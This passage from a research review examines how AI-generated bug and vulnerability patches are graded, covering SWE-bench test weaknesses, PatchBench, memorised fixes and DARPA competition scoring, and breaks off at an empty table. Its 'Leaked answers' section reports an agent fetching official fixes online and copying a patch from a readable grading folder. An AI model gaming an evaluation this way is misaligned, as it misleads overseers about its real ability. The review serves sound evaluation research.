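Inspection can reveal faults that no test covers, and it works on large programs for which nobody has a second test suite. But it is slow, and its results depend on who does it. Martinez and colleagues counted five of Nopol's patches as correct. In 2017, Yu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that study, examined the same bugs and decided that two of the five patches were overfitting. In *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, researchers' verdicts matched those of independent developers for about 89% of patches.

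A careful reader can misjudge even a ten-line program. Smith and colleagues describe another of GenProg's patches for the median program as reasonable apart from some incorrect equality checks kept from the student's code. When two of the three numbers are equal, those checks return their shared value, which is always the median. The checks are therefore right, and the patch is correct for every input.

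Held-out tests apply the same standard to every patch and can check thousands of them with little effort. But they can miss wrong patches and reject valid ones. The instructor's tests caught the median patch that returned the third number only because they included orderings that KLEE's tests did not. Held-out tests and inspection work best together. Qi and colleagues, for example, found errors by inspection and then wrote tests that anyone could run to confirm them.

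The held-out studies also depended on programs small enough to test thoroughly. The model solutions to the six homework assignments are 13 to 24 lines long, and each has one clear purpose. A large system has features that interact, undocumented behaviour that users rely on, and many places where a bug could be. The homework programs also had few of the faults that matter most for security. Of the 8,884 test failures that Smith and colleagues recorded, 8,469 were wrong outputs and only 76 were crashes from invalid memory access. We therefore cannot infer from their experiments how often a patch to a web server or an operating system would be wrong.

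## Language-model fixes for ordinary bugs: added tests and maintainers' judgement

Researchers who test language models on real projects usually use SWE-bench, the benchmark from which Ahmed and colleagues drew their 449 issues. Its 2,294 tasks come from twelve popular Python projects, such as Django. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or request on the code-hosting site GitHub) with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers review and, if they accept it, merge into the main version.

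### How SWE-bench grades a fix

A model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the developers' fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two groups of tests, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else. A patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test in both groups.

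The model does not see these tests, so it cannot fit its patch to them, as GenProg did, unless it remembers them from training.

In 2024 OpenAI recruited 93 developers to find unfair tasks. Three of them rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject a valid fix and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard version. The filtering did little about overfitting because the developers did not have to rate whether the tests would accept a wrong fix, though they could mention it in a comment.

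Most of the tasks are small. The developers judged that about 90% of them would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and the quickest fixes change five lines on average (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Recent models pass nearly all of the tasks. Vals AI, a company that runs its own tests of models, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes at least 90% of them at every difficulty level.

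### Running more tests on solved issues

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, rechecked 877 passing patches from three leading agents of the time. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so Wang and colleagues first ran the rest of each project's existing tests. This exposed 68 patches that broke something those tests covered.

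They then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the developers' patch. It finds the functions that lead to the changed code and asks a language model to write tests for them that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff keeps only the tests that pass 20 times out of 20 with one patch and fail at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour that differed. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure object to a file. The agent's patch stopped the crash, but a reloaded figure no longer had its drawing surface attached. The developers' patch kept the surface available. The issue did not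 require either result.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong. They applied the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches, then added 23 patches that only the projects' own tests had caught. This estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give 31%.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the issue but broke something else, and six were incomplete fixes. One patch that broke something else was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy's check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected the point (1, 2). The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. GenProg's patches to libtiff had similarly removed an overflow check.

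In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on both the agents' and the developers' patches, and reviewed the differences by hand. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. For those tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. One task required the plotting library seaborn to fit curves to data with missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both coordinates, and one agent's patch passed it but raised an error when values were missing from only one.

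As with GenProg, some of the errors came from the grading software. For example, SWE-bench's program for reading test results misread the names of tests whose output took up more than one line. Correcting the program exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified, almost as many as the new tests did.

Boxi Yu, who led that study, then helped develop a more aggressive method, described in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 wrote tests for the code around each fix. It also wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the original tests, then added tests to catch those that its first new tests missed. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. As mentioned earlier, the new tests for 53 tasks were at first too strict.

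| Patches | Check | Share rejected or judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 877 from 3 agents | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| 877 from 3 agents | Project tests, plus PatchDiff differences judged by hand | About 11% (31% if every undecided patch is wrong) |
| 11,041 from 30 agents | *UTBoost* tests | 1.0% |
| 11,041 from 30 agents | *SWE-ABS* tests, leaving out the 53 tasks | 15.2% |
| 11,041 from 30 agents | *SWE-ABS* tests, with those for the 53 tasks corrected | 19.8% |

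The last three rows cover the same patches, so the difference between 1% and 20% comes entirely from the tests. The *SWE-ABS* tests lowered the top-ranked agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

Some of the rejections are debatable. One Django issue was a request for a new way to pass the database password to another program. The developers' patch also converts the password to text, in case it is stored as a number. *SWE-ABS* counts 25 patches without this conversion as wrong. Wang and colleagues might have left them undecided, since the request, at least as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, does not mention numbers. The evidence suggests that at least a tenth of passing patches from 2024 and 2025 agents were wrong, and perhaps a fifth or more.

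Benchmarks with harder tasks can still have weak tests. SWE-Bench Pro is a newer benchmark with larger changes and four programming languages. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, the *SWE-ABS* method lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, which makes the drop somewhat larger than it would be across all tasks.

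### Tests that reject correct fixes

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because many of its tests were too strict. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails.

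The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still well above the 5–10% of tasks that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 to be faulty.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had memorised parts of the benchmark. The company got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of developers' fixes. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter name that was not in the issue, and the model recalled it from a later version of Django.

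OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are faulty. The auditors again found strict tests and vague descriptions, but also weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers cited weak tests more often than any other fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%.

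VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. According to Goargula AI News (2026), an aggregator and so a weaker source, the graders accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

A benchmark score can be about right even when many of the individual verdicts are wrong, because tests that are too strict can offset tests that are too weak. Suppose half of a model's patches are correct, and the tests reject 30% of the correct ones and accept 25% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, 35 correct and 12.5 wrong ones pass on average, so the model scores 47.5%, close to the true figure of 50%. But the strictness makes the passing patches less reliable: 26% of them are wrong, compared with 20% if the tests accepted every correct patch.

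### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI patches to their own projects. Two maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches were for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

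The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic test scores, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

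The adjustment is reasonable but imperfect. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many of the patches they rejected were nearly good enough to merge. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, since the code was already in their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

Maintainers rejected many of the AI patches for reasons other than incorrect behaviour. They gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are signs of overfitting, since a poorly written patch can still work. The 24-point gap includes rejections for all three reasons, so it is not an estimate of how many passing patches are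 wrong.

The reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request), so they may have missed some functional faults. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Because Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, some of this variation may reflect personal standards.

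METR found only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and merge rates was widening. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

METR also checked for overly strict tests by showing the maintainers 31 patches that had failed. These covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. OpenAI's audit suggests that overly strict tests are a more serious problem, but it concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed. METR's sample was small and not random, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

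### Newer models

More recent models' scores also depend heavily on the standard applied. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports two scores for each model on a Snorkel AI benchmark. Claude Opus 5 passed the behaviour tests on 62.1% of the tasks. It succeeded on 34.7% when its solutions also had to meet standards of code quality, such as avoiding bloat and following the project's practices. About 44% of the solutions that passed the behaviour tests therefore fell short only on quality. This suggests that style could account for much of METR's gap too, although, unlike in METR's study, two other language models judged the quality.

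For *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write 150 tasks and set the requirements a solution must meet before the maintainers would merge it. A patch that fails any requirement scores zero, and the others earn points for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a later version also gives zero to any attempt in which the model looked up the solution online.

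Some of the patches counted as failures in these low scores still worked. One task was to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same, but the patch failed a merge requirement because a future change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainers have good reason to object, but this kind of flaw would not make a security fix less effective on the day of its release.

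### Patches that maintainers did merge

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) looked at 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted on GitHub. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, and the unmerged ones tended to fail more automatic checks. This merge rate is not comparable with METR's, because these were live pull requests on a much wider range of projects and tasks. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that failing tests and incomplete fixes were among the common problems in unmerged pull requests for bug fixes.

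Maintainers also merge patches that don't match their descriptions. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged pull requests in which agents had tried to speed up slow code. Only 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload. Additional tests showed that 14 of the 30 had changed the program's behaviour in a way the description did not mention. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code and so could not show that the fix worked.

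*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agents' changes would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of changes, which could explain some of the difference. At the time of merging, the agents' changes that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits, or separate edits, in the pull request.

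## Security benchmarks that add stronger checks

Many security benchmarks check patches less strictly than SWE-bench does. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, three (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) count a vulnerability as fixed once the PoC no longer triggers a sanitizer error. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench's 300 C and C++ tasks. With at most $5 to spend on each task, it passed 97.3% by that measure.

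They then checked which parts of the code Codex had changed. When a sanitizer stops a program, it prints the crash stack, a list of the functions that were running at that moment. Codex changed a function on that list in 81% of its patches. For 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the vulnerability in a function not on the list. For those tasks, 64% of Codex's patches changed a listed function and still stopped the PoC.

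### A guard in the wrong place

One SEC-bench task is CVE-2022-1276, a vulnerability in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. In mruby, a compiler translates a program into simple instructions that a virtual machine carries out. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments to a method. Up to 14 arguments each get their own slot, but the compiler packs 15 or more into an array and passes the array in a single slot.

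In one kind of assignment, two extra values take up slots, so the compiler has to start packing the arguments into an array when there are 13 ordinary ones. The code set this lower limit correctly, but a later line compared the count with 14. A call with 13 ordinary arguments therefore reached the virtual machine as 15 unpacked values. The virtual machine treated the first value as the address of an array and read memory outside the permitted area.

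The developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The agent instead went to where the program had crashed, in the virtual machine, and added a check that the value was an array. This stops the PoC, but the compiler still produces faulty instructions. The agent protected only one of the virtual machine's several routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. If the first argument is an array, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it held all the arguments. The program then continues with the wrong values and reports no error.

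### How PatchBench checks a patch

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch overfitted patches. It has 213 tasks from 32 open-source C and C++ projects, each based on a past vulnerability that the developers fixed outside the crash stack. The researchers prepared a reference fix for each task by hand, because official fixes are not always right. In one case from the graphics library Skia, the commit recorded as the fix changed the format of the fuzzer's input and left the faulty code alone.

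A patch first has to stop variants of the PoC. To find these variants, the researchers ran two fuzzers on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each. The first follows the PoC's path through the code and then branches off, while the second explores more widely. The researchers kept the inputs that caused the reported crash in the vulnerable program but not in the program with the reference fix. The first fuzzer found a median of 33 new variants per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the second. A patch may either reject these inputs or handle them properly, as long as none of them triggers a sanitizer error.

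The fuzzers also produced harmless inputs, which crash neither the vulnerable program nor the one with the reference fix. On these inputs, the patched program must not trigger a sanitizer error and must produce the same final output as the program with the reference fix. Depending on the program, this output may be a decoded value, a parsed object or a generated file.

Finally, the patched program has to pass every project unit test that passes with the reference fix.

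### Results on PatchBench

Shen and colleagues tested eight general-purpose agents and three systems built for a DARPA competition, which the next section covers. The agents had the source code, the sanitizer report and the PoC, and could rerun the PoC as they worked, but had no web access. The last column of the table follows from the others, because a patch that passes all the checks must also stop the PoC.

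| Agent | Stops the PoC | Stops the PoC and its variants | Passes all checks | Share of PoC-stopping patches that fail another check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% | 39% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% | 42% |
| Atlantis (competition) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% | 47% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% | 48% |
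| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% | 43% |
| Buttercup (competition) | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% | 41% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% | 56% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% | 45% |
| RoboDuck (competition) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% | 36% |

On average, the agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks and passed all the checks in 45.3%, so grading by the PoC alone makes the success rate look 1.83 times as high. It also hides progress, since replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.6 Sol in the OpenHands agent raised the PoC score by only 2 percentage points but the full score by 16.

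RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but its patches that stopped the PoC were about as reliable as Codex's. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a patch cares more about that reliability than about the number of tasks solved. RoboDuck also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it lets the model end a run without a patch, for example when the model is not confident enough. Its result does not show that this option makes the remaining patches more reliable, because the tasks on which RoboDuck produced a working patch may have been easier.

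The checks also separate patches that leave an attack open from those that fail in other ways. Codex stopped the PoC in 207 tasks, but in 33 of them (16%) at least one variant still worked. In another 48 (23%), the patch stopped every variant but failed on harmless inputs or unit tests. Of Claude Code's patches that stopped the PoC, 23% failed to stop at least one variant and 19% failed only the other checks.

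The most common mistake, as in mruby, was adding a guard near the crash that covered too few cases. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures and 47 of Claude Code's 87. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one list just before it overflowed, but other inputs could carry the same bad values into different lists. Some agents removed features instead. In nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, Buttercup prevented an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

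Shen and colleagues gave three agents up to $25 per task, recorded their results at every $5, and found that spending more barely helped. Codex rose from 59.2% to 61.5% at $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code reached 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 46.4%. In the main experiment, 67 of the 213 tasks were not solved by any agent.

Even the full set of checks accepts some wrong patches. Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis left part of the root cause in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* also warns that a patch can pass the PoC, the tests and fuzzed variants and still leave other ways to reach the defect.

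These rates are for difficult vulnerabilities. The developers' fix was outside the functions on the crash stack in every PatchBench task, but in fewer than a third of SEC-bench's. When the fault is in a function on the crash stack, a patch to the functions on that stack is more likely to be right. The failure rate for an ordinary mix of vulnerabilities may therefore be lower, though the studies below did not select for this difficulty and their rates are not much better.

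### Memorised fixes

Past vulnerabilities have public fixes, which a model may have seen in training. Shen and colleagues developed a score for how similar two patches are. It compares the lines they add and remove, ignoring comments and the wording of messages, and it also compares the surrounding code. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 against the developers' fix. On 100 hand-labelled patches, this threshold produced no false alarms.

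On SEC-bench, 22.0% of patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol counted as memorised, as did 27.7% from Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 24.3% from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the same models saw only the faulty code and could not explore the project, the average was 11%. Shen and colleagues suggest the extra context helps agents recall more. Another explanation is that the context helps them find the right place, where there may be only one natural repair, such as a missing bounds check. The score can't distinguish a remembered patch from an independently written one that looks the same.

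To prevent copying, Shen and colleagues moved each PatchBench vulnerability into the newest version of the project that could still contain it. They then rewrote the surrounding code with changes such as renaming variables and restructuring loops. The share of patches counted as memorised fell to between 0% and 1.4%. Some of that fall may reflect the difficulty of the tasks, since about 40% of the patches changed different parts of the code from the reference fix.

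Comparing a model's results on bugs fixed before and after its training data ends is a cleaner way to measure memorisation. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) did this with 534 bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Gemini 3 Pro stopped 77.8% of the crashes that developers had fixed before the cutoff and 72.9% of those they fixed later. Its patches had the same logic as the developers' fix for 16.7% of the earlier bugs and 13.6% of the later ones. If memorisation explains these gaps, it adds only a few percentage points to the scores.

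*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 older models on 15 known Java vulnerabilities and 41 artificial variants, made by altering the official fixes so that they no longer worked. The models repaired the known vulnerabilities more often, which may be a sign of memorisation. But 28 of the 41 variants came from four vulnerabilities, so the result could depend on how hard those four were.

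### Leaked answers

An agent can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Le and colleagues saw this happen in three ways in their own test runs with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With web search on, the agent fetched the official fix for a bug in the Go package xz and followed it. In a run with the project's full version history, it searched for an earlier fix to a related bug and found the same change it needed. In an early version of the test setup, the agent could read the folder with the grading files, and it reproduced the official patch for a PHP bug from there.

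A human developer would also check the history of a recurring bug, so this behaviour is not necessarily cheating. But it makes the score a poor predictor of performance on new vulnerabilities, which have no published fix. Six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets in the survey, including SEC-bench, leave the full version history in place, and none of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level.

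The instructions given to an agent also affect its score. When Le and colleagues told an agent how to build and test each project, it stopped the PoC for 92% of C and C++ bugs, up from 72%. The share of bugs for which its patches passed the developers' own tests rose only from 28% to 36%. Two benchmarks that give different instructions can therefore report very different PoC scores for the same model, even though the quality of its patches differs much less.

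### Tests from the developers' own fix

When developers fix a bug, they often add a test for it, as PHP's developers did for range(). Le and colleagues used such tests to grade patches for 112 past bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. Each patch had to build, stop the PoC in all ten runs, and pass both the project's old regression tests and the developers' new test. The researchers ran three Claude models once each in the same agent, without showing them the PoC.

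| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes old regression tests | Passes developers' new test | Share of PoC-stopping patches that fail the new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The old regression tests rejected few patches from any model. A project that relies on those tests and a PoC would therefore accept most of the patches that fail the new test.

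Newer models are getting better at writing patches that pass the developers' tests. Over all three models that Le and colleagues tested, developer-test passes rose by 16.9 percentage points and PoC passes by 12.5. Le and colleagues write that developer-test results improve much more slowly than PoC results, but their numbers show this only between Sonnet 4.0 and Sonnet 4.5. A third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stop the PoC still fail the developers' tests.

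Yu, Shi and colleagues had already done a larger experiment of this kind, reported in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026). They ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, five times on each of 209 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. The tools produced 2,952 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the old tests, but 1,250 of these (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests. The two studies are not fully independent, because Wenxuan Shi and Xinyu Xing worked on both and the PHP range() bug appears in each.

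The failures clustered by vulnerability. For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities, the tools produced patches that passed the basic checks, but none passed the new test in up to 30 attempts. For another 65, every patch that passed the basic checks also passed the new test. Because of this kind of variation between bugs, which the theory section described, ten passing patches for the same vulnerability are much weaker evidence than ten independent successes.

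Yu and colleagues also read all 1,702 patches that passed the new tests. They judged 74% equivalent to the developers' fix and most of the others correct but slower or less clear. The remaining 172 (10%) were wrong because they bypassed a security or functional check instead of repairing the fault. If every patch that failed the new tests was also wrong, 48% of the patches that passed the basic checks were wrong.

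### Java and the Linux kernel

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 patches for 64 Java vulnerabilities from the Vul4J collection. A version of Gemini Flash (the paper gives both 2.0 and 3.0) wrote each patch in one attempt, without seeing the rest of the project or any test results. Only 24.8% of the patches compiled, stopped the attack and passed the project's tests. This is a success rate for first drafts, so it isn't comparable with the failure rates above, which cover only patches that stopped the PoC.

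Of the patches, 51.4% failed both the attack test and the functional tests. This figure may overstate how badly they did, because the attack tests in Vul4J are themselves unit tests and the functional score may count the same failure again. The median patch passed 99.9% of the functional tests. The 10.3% of patches that passed every functional test but left the vulnerability open are more worrying. Of the 80 patches that stopped the attack, 79 also passed the project's tests, which fits Le and colleagues' finding that old tests reject few such patches. The model fixed 45% of infinite-loop vulnerabilities, but none of its 40 patches for faulty input validation worked.

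Kernel patches are harder to check. *SoK: From Finding to Deployment*, a 2026 survey of the life cycle of kernel bugs, explains that the kernel has no comprehensive test suite that can validate a patch with little effort, and that a wrong patch may freeze the system or silently corrupt data without failing any test. The PoC can also be unreliable because many kernel bugs depend on timing, so in *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran PoCs repeatedly for ten minutes on 26 virtual machines. Under this stricter test, the success rate of an earlier repair method fell from the reported 5.4% to 1.4%.

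The researchers' own method, using GPT-5, stopped the crash for 43% of 143 memory bugs. They also examined by hand 31 patches from the older GPT-4o that had stopped the crash. Ten appeared to be correct, seven changed the right functions without properly fixing the cause, and 14 were wrong.

In Huang and colleagues' larger study, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74% of the crashes, and for 20% of the bugs its patch had the same logic as the developers' fix. A language model made that comparison, and it agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time on a set of earlier patches. The true success rate should lie between the two figures, since a correct patch must stop the crash but can use a different approach from the developers'. One experiment suggests that many of the crash-stopping patches only suppress the symptom. When Gemini 3 Pro could test its patches against the PoC while working, the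 share of crashes it stopped rose from 58% to 75%, but the share of bugs for which it matched the developers' fix stayed at 15%.

### Valid fixes that fail the checks

A bug can have more than one acceptable fix, so a patch that differs from the reference fix may still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined such differences on SWE-bench and, in most cases, could not decide whether they were errors.

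Developers' security tests can also be so narrow that they reject good patches. One test in Yu and colleagues' collection gives the XML library libxml2 a file in which an element is declared as a substitute for itself, and expects a particular error message. A patch that safely rejected the file with a different message would fail. Yu and colleagues excluded fixes that added features, so no test in their study requires behaviour that is new to the program. They reviewed the 1,702 passing patches to find wrong ones that the tests had accepted, but this review did not cover good patches that the tests had rejected. They also analysed the failures, and one cause they identify is that patches did not follow the developers' intention. Another maintainer might accept some of those patches.

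Le and colleagues describe a pass on the developers' test as evidence that a patch fits the maintainers' intent, not as proof that it is correct. They also found that good patches can fail because of conflicting edits to test files. In the Go web framework Fiber, the agent fixed the bug correctly but updated a test file that the developers' fix also changed. The grading program could not combine the two versions and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run, and the researchers now restore the original test files before grading. If a quarter of Opus 4.7's 33 failures were valid alternative fixes, about 25% of its patches that stop the PoC would still be wrong.

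PatchBench answers the objection better. It compares only the program's final output, so a patch can reach the right result by a different method. Shen and colleagues also ran the program with the reference fix three times and discarded any input whose output varied. They then examined all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and concluded that none fixed the vulnerability properly. This is good evidence that the comparison isn't too strict, although the researchers were checking their own benchmark and reviewed only one agent. The review also left out the other 30 patches that stopped every PoC variant but failed a unit test or triggered a sanitizer error on a harmless input.

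Another approach is to attack the patched program instead of comparing it with a reference. *P2Patch* did this for 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java. The researchers prepared attacks that the repair agent never saw, and kept those that worked on the vulnerable program but not after the official fix. Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1% of these attacks. The test doesn't penalise unusual repairs, because a patch can block an attack by any method, but it gives little evidence about whether the program still works properly.

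The same study shows that official fixes can also be wrong. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and a malicious archive could make it write files outside the chosen folder. The developers' 2016 fix checked that the path of each new file began with the folder's path. If the folder was called target, a file in a neighbouring folder called target_EVIL passed the check, because its path began with the same characters. The developers closed this gap in 2025. Before then, an AI patch that closed it would have been safer than the official fix, but a comparison with that fix could have counted the difference as an error. Across the study, the single-pass patches blocked 42.1% of the attacks that still worked after the official fixes.

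Benchmark designers can also rewrite the tests. *PatchEval-Verified* is a set of 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python programs. Its tests are designed to check whether an attack still works, without requiring a fix to use the same method as the official patch. The agent Opencode with the model Qwen3.7 Plus passed the tests for 144 of the 230 vulnerabilities (62.6%).

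## Trials on new vulnerabilities: the DARPA competition and the 1Password study

Two trials reduced the risk of memorised fixes by using vulnerabilities that were new to the models. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition organised by the US military's research agency DARPA, used vulnerabilities planted in real software. About 80% of the patches from the top two teams were correct. An experiment by the password-manager company 1Password used six serious vulnerabilities that had become public only weeks earlier, and 26% of the patches were correct.

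### The competition and its scoring

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system had to find vulnerabilities, prove them with a PoC and patch them without human help. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The scored challenges came from 24 open-source projects in C and Java and contained 63 vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of these, modelling them on past bugs.

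The fullest analysis of the results is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), by Cen Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the organisers' database. Some of them were organisers, and others were members of three competing teams, including the winner.

To count as correct, a patch had to keep the program working and stop every PoC that any team had found. A correct patch earned 6 points if submitted immediately, falling to 3 just before the deadline. Errors reduced a team's total for the challenge by a negligible amount if 90% of its submissions were right, by 6% if half were right, and by 13% if 40% were right. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of submissions that were right.

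Teams therefore lost far more points by waiting than by submitting a wrong patch. A team that immediately submitted one correct patch and one wrong one would earn about 5.6 of the 6 points, while a team that spent all the available time checking and submitted only the correct patch would earn 3. A team that immediately submitted one correct patch and five wrong ones would still earn 3.1.

Teams risked a large penalty for errors only when they vouched for their work by submitting a bundle, which linked a patch to the PoC or report for the same vulnerability. A correct bundle earned up to 7 more points and an incorrect one lost up to 7. Of the eight incorrect bundles in the final, seven failed because the patch was wrong. The organisers based the points on how much developer time a submission would save or waste, not on the damage a wrong patch might do once deployed.

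### How accurate the patches were

| Team | Submitted patches that were correct | Points lost through inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
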